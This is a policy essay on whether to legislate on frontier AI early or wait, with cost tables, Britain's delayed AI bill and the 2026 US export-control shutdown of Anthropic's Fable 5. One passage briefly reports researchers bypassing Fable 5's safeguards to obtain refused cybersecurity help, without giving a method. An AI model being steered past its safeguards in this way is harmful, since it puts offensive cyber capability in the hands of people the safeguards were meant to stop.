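In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, private companies adopt a new technology too early because other people bear part of the damage. A uniform tax would slow adoption in every sector but could not change the order in which sectors adopt, which matters because the most profitable uses are not always the safest. They find that governments can improve on an unregulated market by keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk looks low enough.

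The figures of 40 and 60 years are illustrative, and companies have already adopted AI far faster. The model has no separate development stage, so it cannot represent the test incidents of July 2026, which happened before any release. Acemoglu and Lensman themselves warn that nobody has good values for the main parameters.

In the model, waiting means holding back the technology while society learns about it. A government that postpones a law while companies keep releasing stronger models is also waiting for information, but it is allowing releases that may be irreversible. The model does not support postponing the law unless the risks are small or the government could still act in time.

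Other economists dispute the assumption about learning. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, cites work by Joshua Gans in which people learn about a technology by using it, which generally favours faster adoption. Slowing development can also add risk. In Gan's model, some of the danger builds up every month that an AI system of a given ability is in use, so slower progress means longer exposure at each level, though it also gives safety research more time to catch up. Gan finds that safety knowledge is worth most when it comes early, because it reduces every later risk. This finding supports collecting information early more than it supports an early limit on what developers may build.

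*Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) proposes combining a fixed tax on risky research with a firm limit on how much a company may experiment. This policy, which the paper compares to a regulatory sandbox, is meant to do reasonably well however the company learns. Officials would not have to predict what the company will discover, but they would still have to choose the limit.

### A worked example

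Whether to legislate early or wait depends partly on how likely the harm is. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a frontier model might cause a loss of £15 billion, and that a full rule, with compulsory tests and approval before release, would cost £2 billion and prevent the loss completely. If the government waits, the expected cost is the probability of the harm multiplied by £15 billion. Legislating early therefore has the lower expected cost only if that probability is above 2/15, or about 13.3%.

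The government could also require developers only to report incidents and test results. Suppose this costs £0.5 billion and halves the loss, because developers notice and fix some problems when they have to report them. The table gives the expected cost of each option in billions of pounds.

| Probability of harm | Wait | Reporting duty | Full rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.75 | 0.88 | 2.00 |
| 10% | 1.50 | 1.25 | 2.00 |
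| 13.3% | 2.00 | 1.50 | 2.00 |
| 25% | 3.75 | 2.38 | 2.00 |

At a probability of 10%, waiting is cheaper than the full rule, but the reporting duty is cheaper than both. It remains the cheapest option for any probability between 6.7% and 20%, so people who disagree strongly about the danger could still agree on it.

The comparison so far assumes that the government learns nothing as time passes. Suppose instead that it will always find out whether the harm is coming in time to pass the full rule. If the probability of harm is 10%, waiting costs only 10% of £2 billion, or £0.2 billion, while starting with the reporting duty costs £0.7 billion. This is the best argument for waiting, but it assumes that the government gets the warning at no cost. If the warning comes only from developers' reports, a government that has not imposed a reporting duty never receives it, and waiting still costs £1.5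 billion.

The warning may also come too late. The next table keeps the probability at 10% and assumes the government would be warned even without a reporting duty. The duty still halves any loss that happens before the full rule is in place.

| How often the harm comes before the rule | Wait, then full rule if needed | Reporting duty, then full rule if needed |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.20 | 0.70 |
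| Half the time | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Nine times in ten | 1.37 | 1.20 |

Waiting loses its advantage once harm comes more than two-thirds of the time before legislators can act. How often that happens depends on the legislature as well as the technology, since a government that needs two years to pass a law has to foresee the danger two years ahead.

How much of the £15 billion is at stake depends on how much of the damage is irreversible. If the government could later repair two-thirds of the damage at little cost, the loss would shrink to £5 billion, and the full rule would be worth its price only above a probability of 40%.

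A government can't decide whether to legislate sooner from the speed of progress alone, because fast progress can strengthen or weaken the case. It leaves less time between a warning and the harm, and it may make the harm larger. If the loss doubled to £30 billion, the full rule would break even with waiting at 6.7%. But fast progress also makes a rule more likely to be out of date. If the full rule could prevent only half of that larger loss by the time it applied, the break-even point would return to 13.3%.

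The example leaves out how hard it is to repeal a bad law, and nobody knows the true probabilities. Still, it suggests that a government that waits should be able to say where its warning will come from and how quickly it could act on it.

### Britain's postponed bill

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The King's Speech that July was more tentative, committing the new government only to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" (Jones, 2026, *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*).

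Ministers were supposed to have a draft bill ready at the end of 2024, but nothing appeared, according to Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King's Speech* (2026), an opinion piece by the sponsor of a private member's bill on AI. By July 2025 they were planning to consult first. Lord Vallance warned the Lords against rushing and said that taking time might give Britain "the best regulation in this area" (Hansard, 2025). He also accepted that the law would have to keep changing because AI was advancing quickly. That weakens the case for delay, since a law that needs regular revision does not have to be perfect at the start.

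In the same exchange, Viscount Colville of Culross cited Google's release of its Gemini 2.5 model in March 2025 as an example of a broken promise, because it came without the safety documentation that he said companies had voluntarily agreed to publish. Lord Vallance replied by describing AISI's work with developers and did not commit the government to compulsory testing.

According to Computer Weekly, the consultation had not appeared by March 2026, although the government had indicated that action on frontier AI would need an act of Parliament. The King's Speech of 13 May 2026 contained no AI bill.

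Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister that summer, but the policy did not change. In the autumn Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that Britain lacked the energy and data centres to build superintelligence, and that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, put the copyright argument to John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, who thought Narayan was overstating the law. A developer that trains on unlicensed material risks a lawsuit from the owners but is not banned from building a model. Copyright law also does not address whether a model trained in California is safe to use in Britain.

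On 30 November Burnham told a committee of MPs that AI might soon be able to improve itself with little or no human involvement. The 10 Downing Street release *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four guardrails on which he wants international agreement. People should be able to tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check that developers are managing those risks. AI should serve the public and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

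Burnham hopes to agree a "Manchester Compact" on these lines while Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. For now he has asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with evaluation. The government also announced a new cabinet committee on AI and said it would pass the cyber security bill already before Parliament, but it did not mention a bill on frontier AI.

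Within a week, Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected mandatory independent checks before release as "counter-productive", according to EconoTimes' *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight* (2026). He argued that Britain depends on the best American systems and should avoid rules that make them harder to get. This position fits Burnham's third guardrail only if the checks are voluntary, happen at some other time or begin only after an international agreement.

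Developers might launch elsewhere first if Britain required approval, but a duty to report incidents need not delay a launch. The lack of such a law also did not protect AISI's access to new models in September.

Britain learned something by waiting. It saw the EU postpone its high-risk rules, and it can now copy incident-reporting duties that three American states have drafted. The July incidents also gave it a reason to cover developers' own tests. But the government could have gathered more evidence through the consultation it promised. Almost two and a half years after the first King's Speech, it has no published draft to introduce if the danger suddenly becomes clearer, and it would first have to decide what it wants a law to do.

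### American controls without a statute

American officials did not have a frontier AI law either, but they intervened anyway in June 2026. The White House had begun preparing an executive order after Anthropic announced Mythos and its hacking abilities in April. In May, it cancelled a signing ceremony hours before it was due to start, after David Sacks, its former AI adviser, and other technology leaders reportedly called to object. Lawfare reported that the loudest objection was about losing ground to China, but that critics also feared a voluntary review could become a licensing system.

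President Trump signed a revised version, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) opens by crediting American success partly to a refusal to stifle innovation "with overly burdensome regulation". The order told a group led by the National Security Agency to design a voluntary framework for reviewing new models. Developers would give the government access for up to 30 days before release, down from 90 in the earlier draft.

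Ten days later, before the framework had been written, the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic using export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive goods, software and technology to foreigners. It ordered Anthropic to cut off access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all foreign nationals, including those it employed, and reportedly gave it as little as 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

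The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* says that Amazon researchers had reportedly bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to perform cybersecurity tasks it was meant to refuse. Anthropic replied that other available models could do the same things, and more than 100 cybersecurity leaders agreed in an open letter. An unnamed White House official called the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

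Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July, after 19 days. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the company had agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Mythos 5 became available again only to approved American organisations.

OpenAI had planned an open launch of GPT-5.6, but on 26 June it released the model only to a small group of partners whose participation it had shared with the government. It said it did this at the government's request. It added that it did not think this kind of process "should become the long-term default", according to Stratfor's *Laissez-Faire Licensing*. The administration approved a broad launch on 8 July.

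Officials finished the framework in August but did not publish it (CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). On 29 September Trump announced that AI companies had signed a separate voluntary accord on internal and external reviews. He praised their "self-policing" and said the Justice Department and the FBI already provided regulation (Business Standard's *Trump, top tech firms sign accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026).

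### Does this amount to licensing?

In August, the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, published Adam Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). Conner argues that no single step created a licensing system, but that together the steps let the administration decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. In Conner's view, OpenAI's cooperation was voluntary only in name, because the company had just seen what happened to Anthropic. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Conner, 2026), published in Lawfare in October, asked which models the framework covers, who has seen it and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

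The administration's order states that nothing in the relevant section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. No statute obliged OpenAI to wait for approval, and OpenAI described its decision as a response to a request.

GPT-5.6 supports Conner better than Fable 5 does, because OpenAI had a finished product and waited for official approval to release it. Anthropic had already released Fable 5 when the government acted, so that case was closer to a product recall than to the refusal of a licence. It is unknown whether OpenAI could safely have refused to wait, but it had good reason not to risk it after seeing the government switch off a rival's main product.

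Conner's reading has support beyond Trump's opponents on the left. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, also concluded that the order had set up an involuntary advance-approval system. The administration's denial is legally correct, but in practice the order differed little from licensing for the largest developers that summer.

### Flexibility or discretion?

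Defenders of waiting can point out that the government responded to a new kind of cyber risk within about two months of Anthropic's announcement, whereas the EU took more than three years to pass the AI Act. The government also changed course quickly, lifting the controls on Fable 5 after 19 days and clearing GPT-5.6 in less than two weeks. A statute drafted in 2024 would probably have relied on a compute threshold and might have given officials no way to deal with a safeguard that failed after release.

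Waiting may also lead to a better law. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* points out that the order rules out licensing but still has the government build a benchmark to determine when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold. Congress could eventually use such a benchmark instead of a count of training operations, after officials had tried it on real models.

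Critics answer that only the government kept its flexibility. A developer could not look up the standard its model had to meet, how long a review would take or how to appeal. Axios' *AI+ Government* called the result a "shadow AI policy", and PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reported that some in the industry were longing for Biden-style regulation. Most of the companies that had seen the framework were large. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview, and that a coalition of left and right wanted the document published.

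The government also ran into the problem of outdated law when it took a general service offline using export rules that normally restrict particular uses, such as developing a weapon. An essay in the Harvard Law Review calls these rules a strained fit. A Biden-era rule included a category that would have covered the trained parameters of AI models, but the Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025.

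Secrecy also makes favouritism hard to rule out. The Pentagon had been in a dispute with Anthropic since early 2026 and had labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggested that this dispute, more than any real alarm about the model, explained the shutdown. This is unproven, and Conner accepts that the action may have been legitimate. A published standard would at least have let outsiders check whether the government treated Anthropic like any other company.

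Officials have a reason to keep some details secret, because attackers could learn from the tests. But they can still publish what triggers a review. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, notes that export rules have for decades stated which encryption key lengths and computer speeds they cover, while the government's assessment methods stayed classified. De Mooy accepts that it is reasonable to review powerful models before release, and asks for published thresholds, time limits and someone accountable for the outcome.

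The critics have the stronger argument about the United States. Waiting did not spare developers from regulation, and a 19-day worldwide shutdown disrupted customers more than publishing a safety framework would have. The speed that defenders praise did not require secrecy, since Congress could give officials an emergency power with published criteria and a time limit. The FRONTIER Act attempts this with a 45-day suspension power.

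Britain's delay has had a different effect, because its ministers have no comparable leverage over the main developers. They can still choose almost any kind of law, but they have mostly had to rely on requests, which developers can ignore without breaking any rule.

A new American statute would not necessarily stop officials from acting at their own discretion, because they could still use export controls when the new procedure was inconvenient. Conner therefore wants Congress to require disclosure and allow court review whenever the government restricts a model, whichever power it uses.
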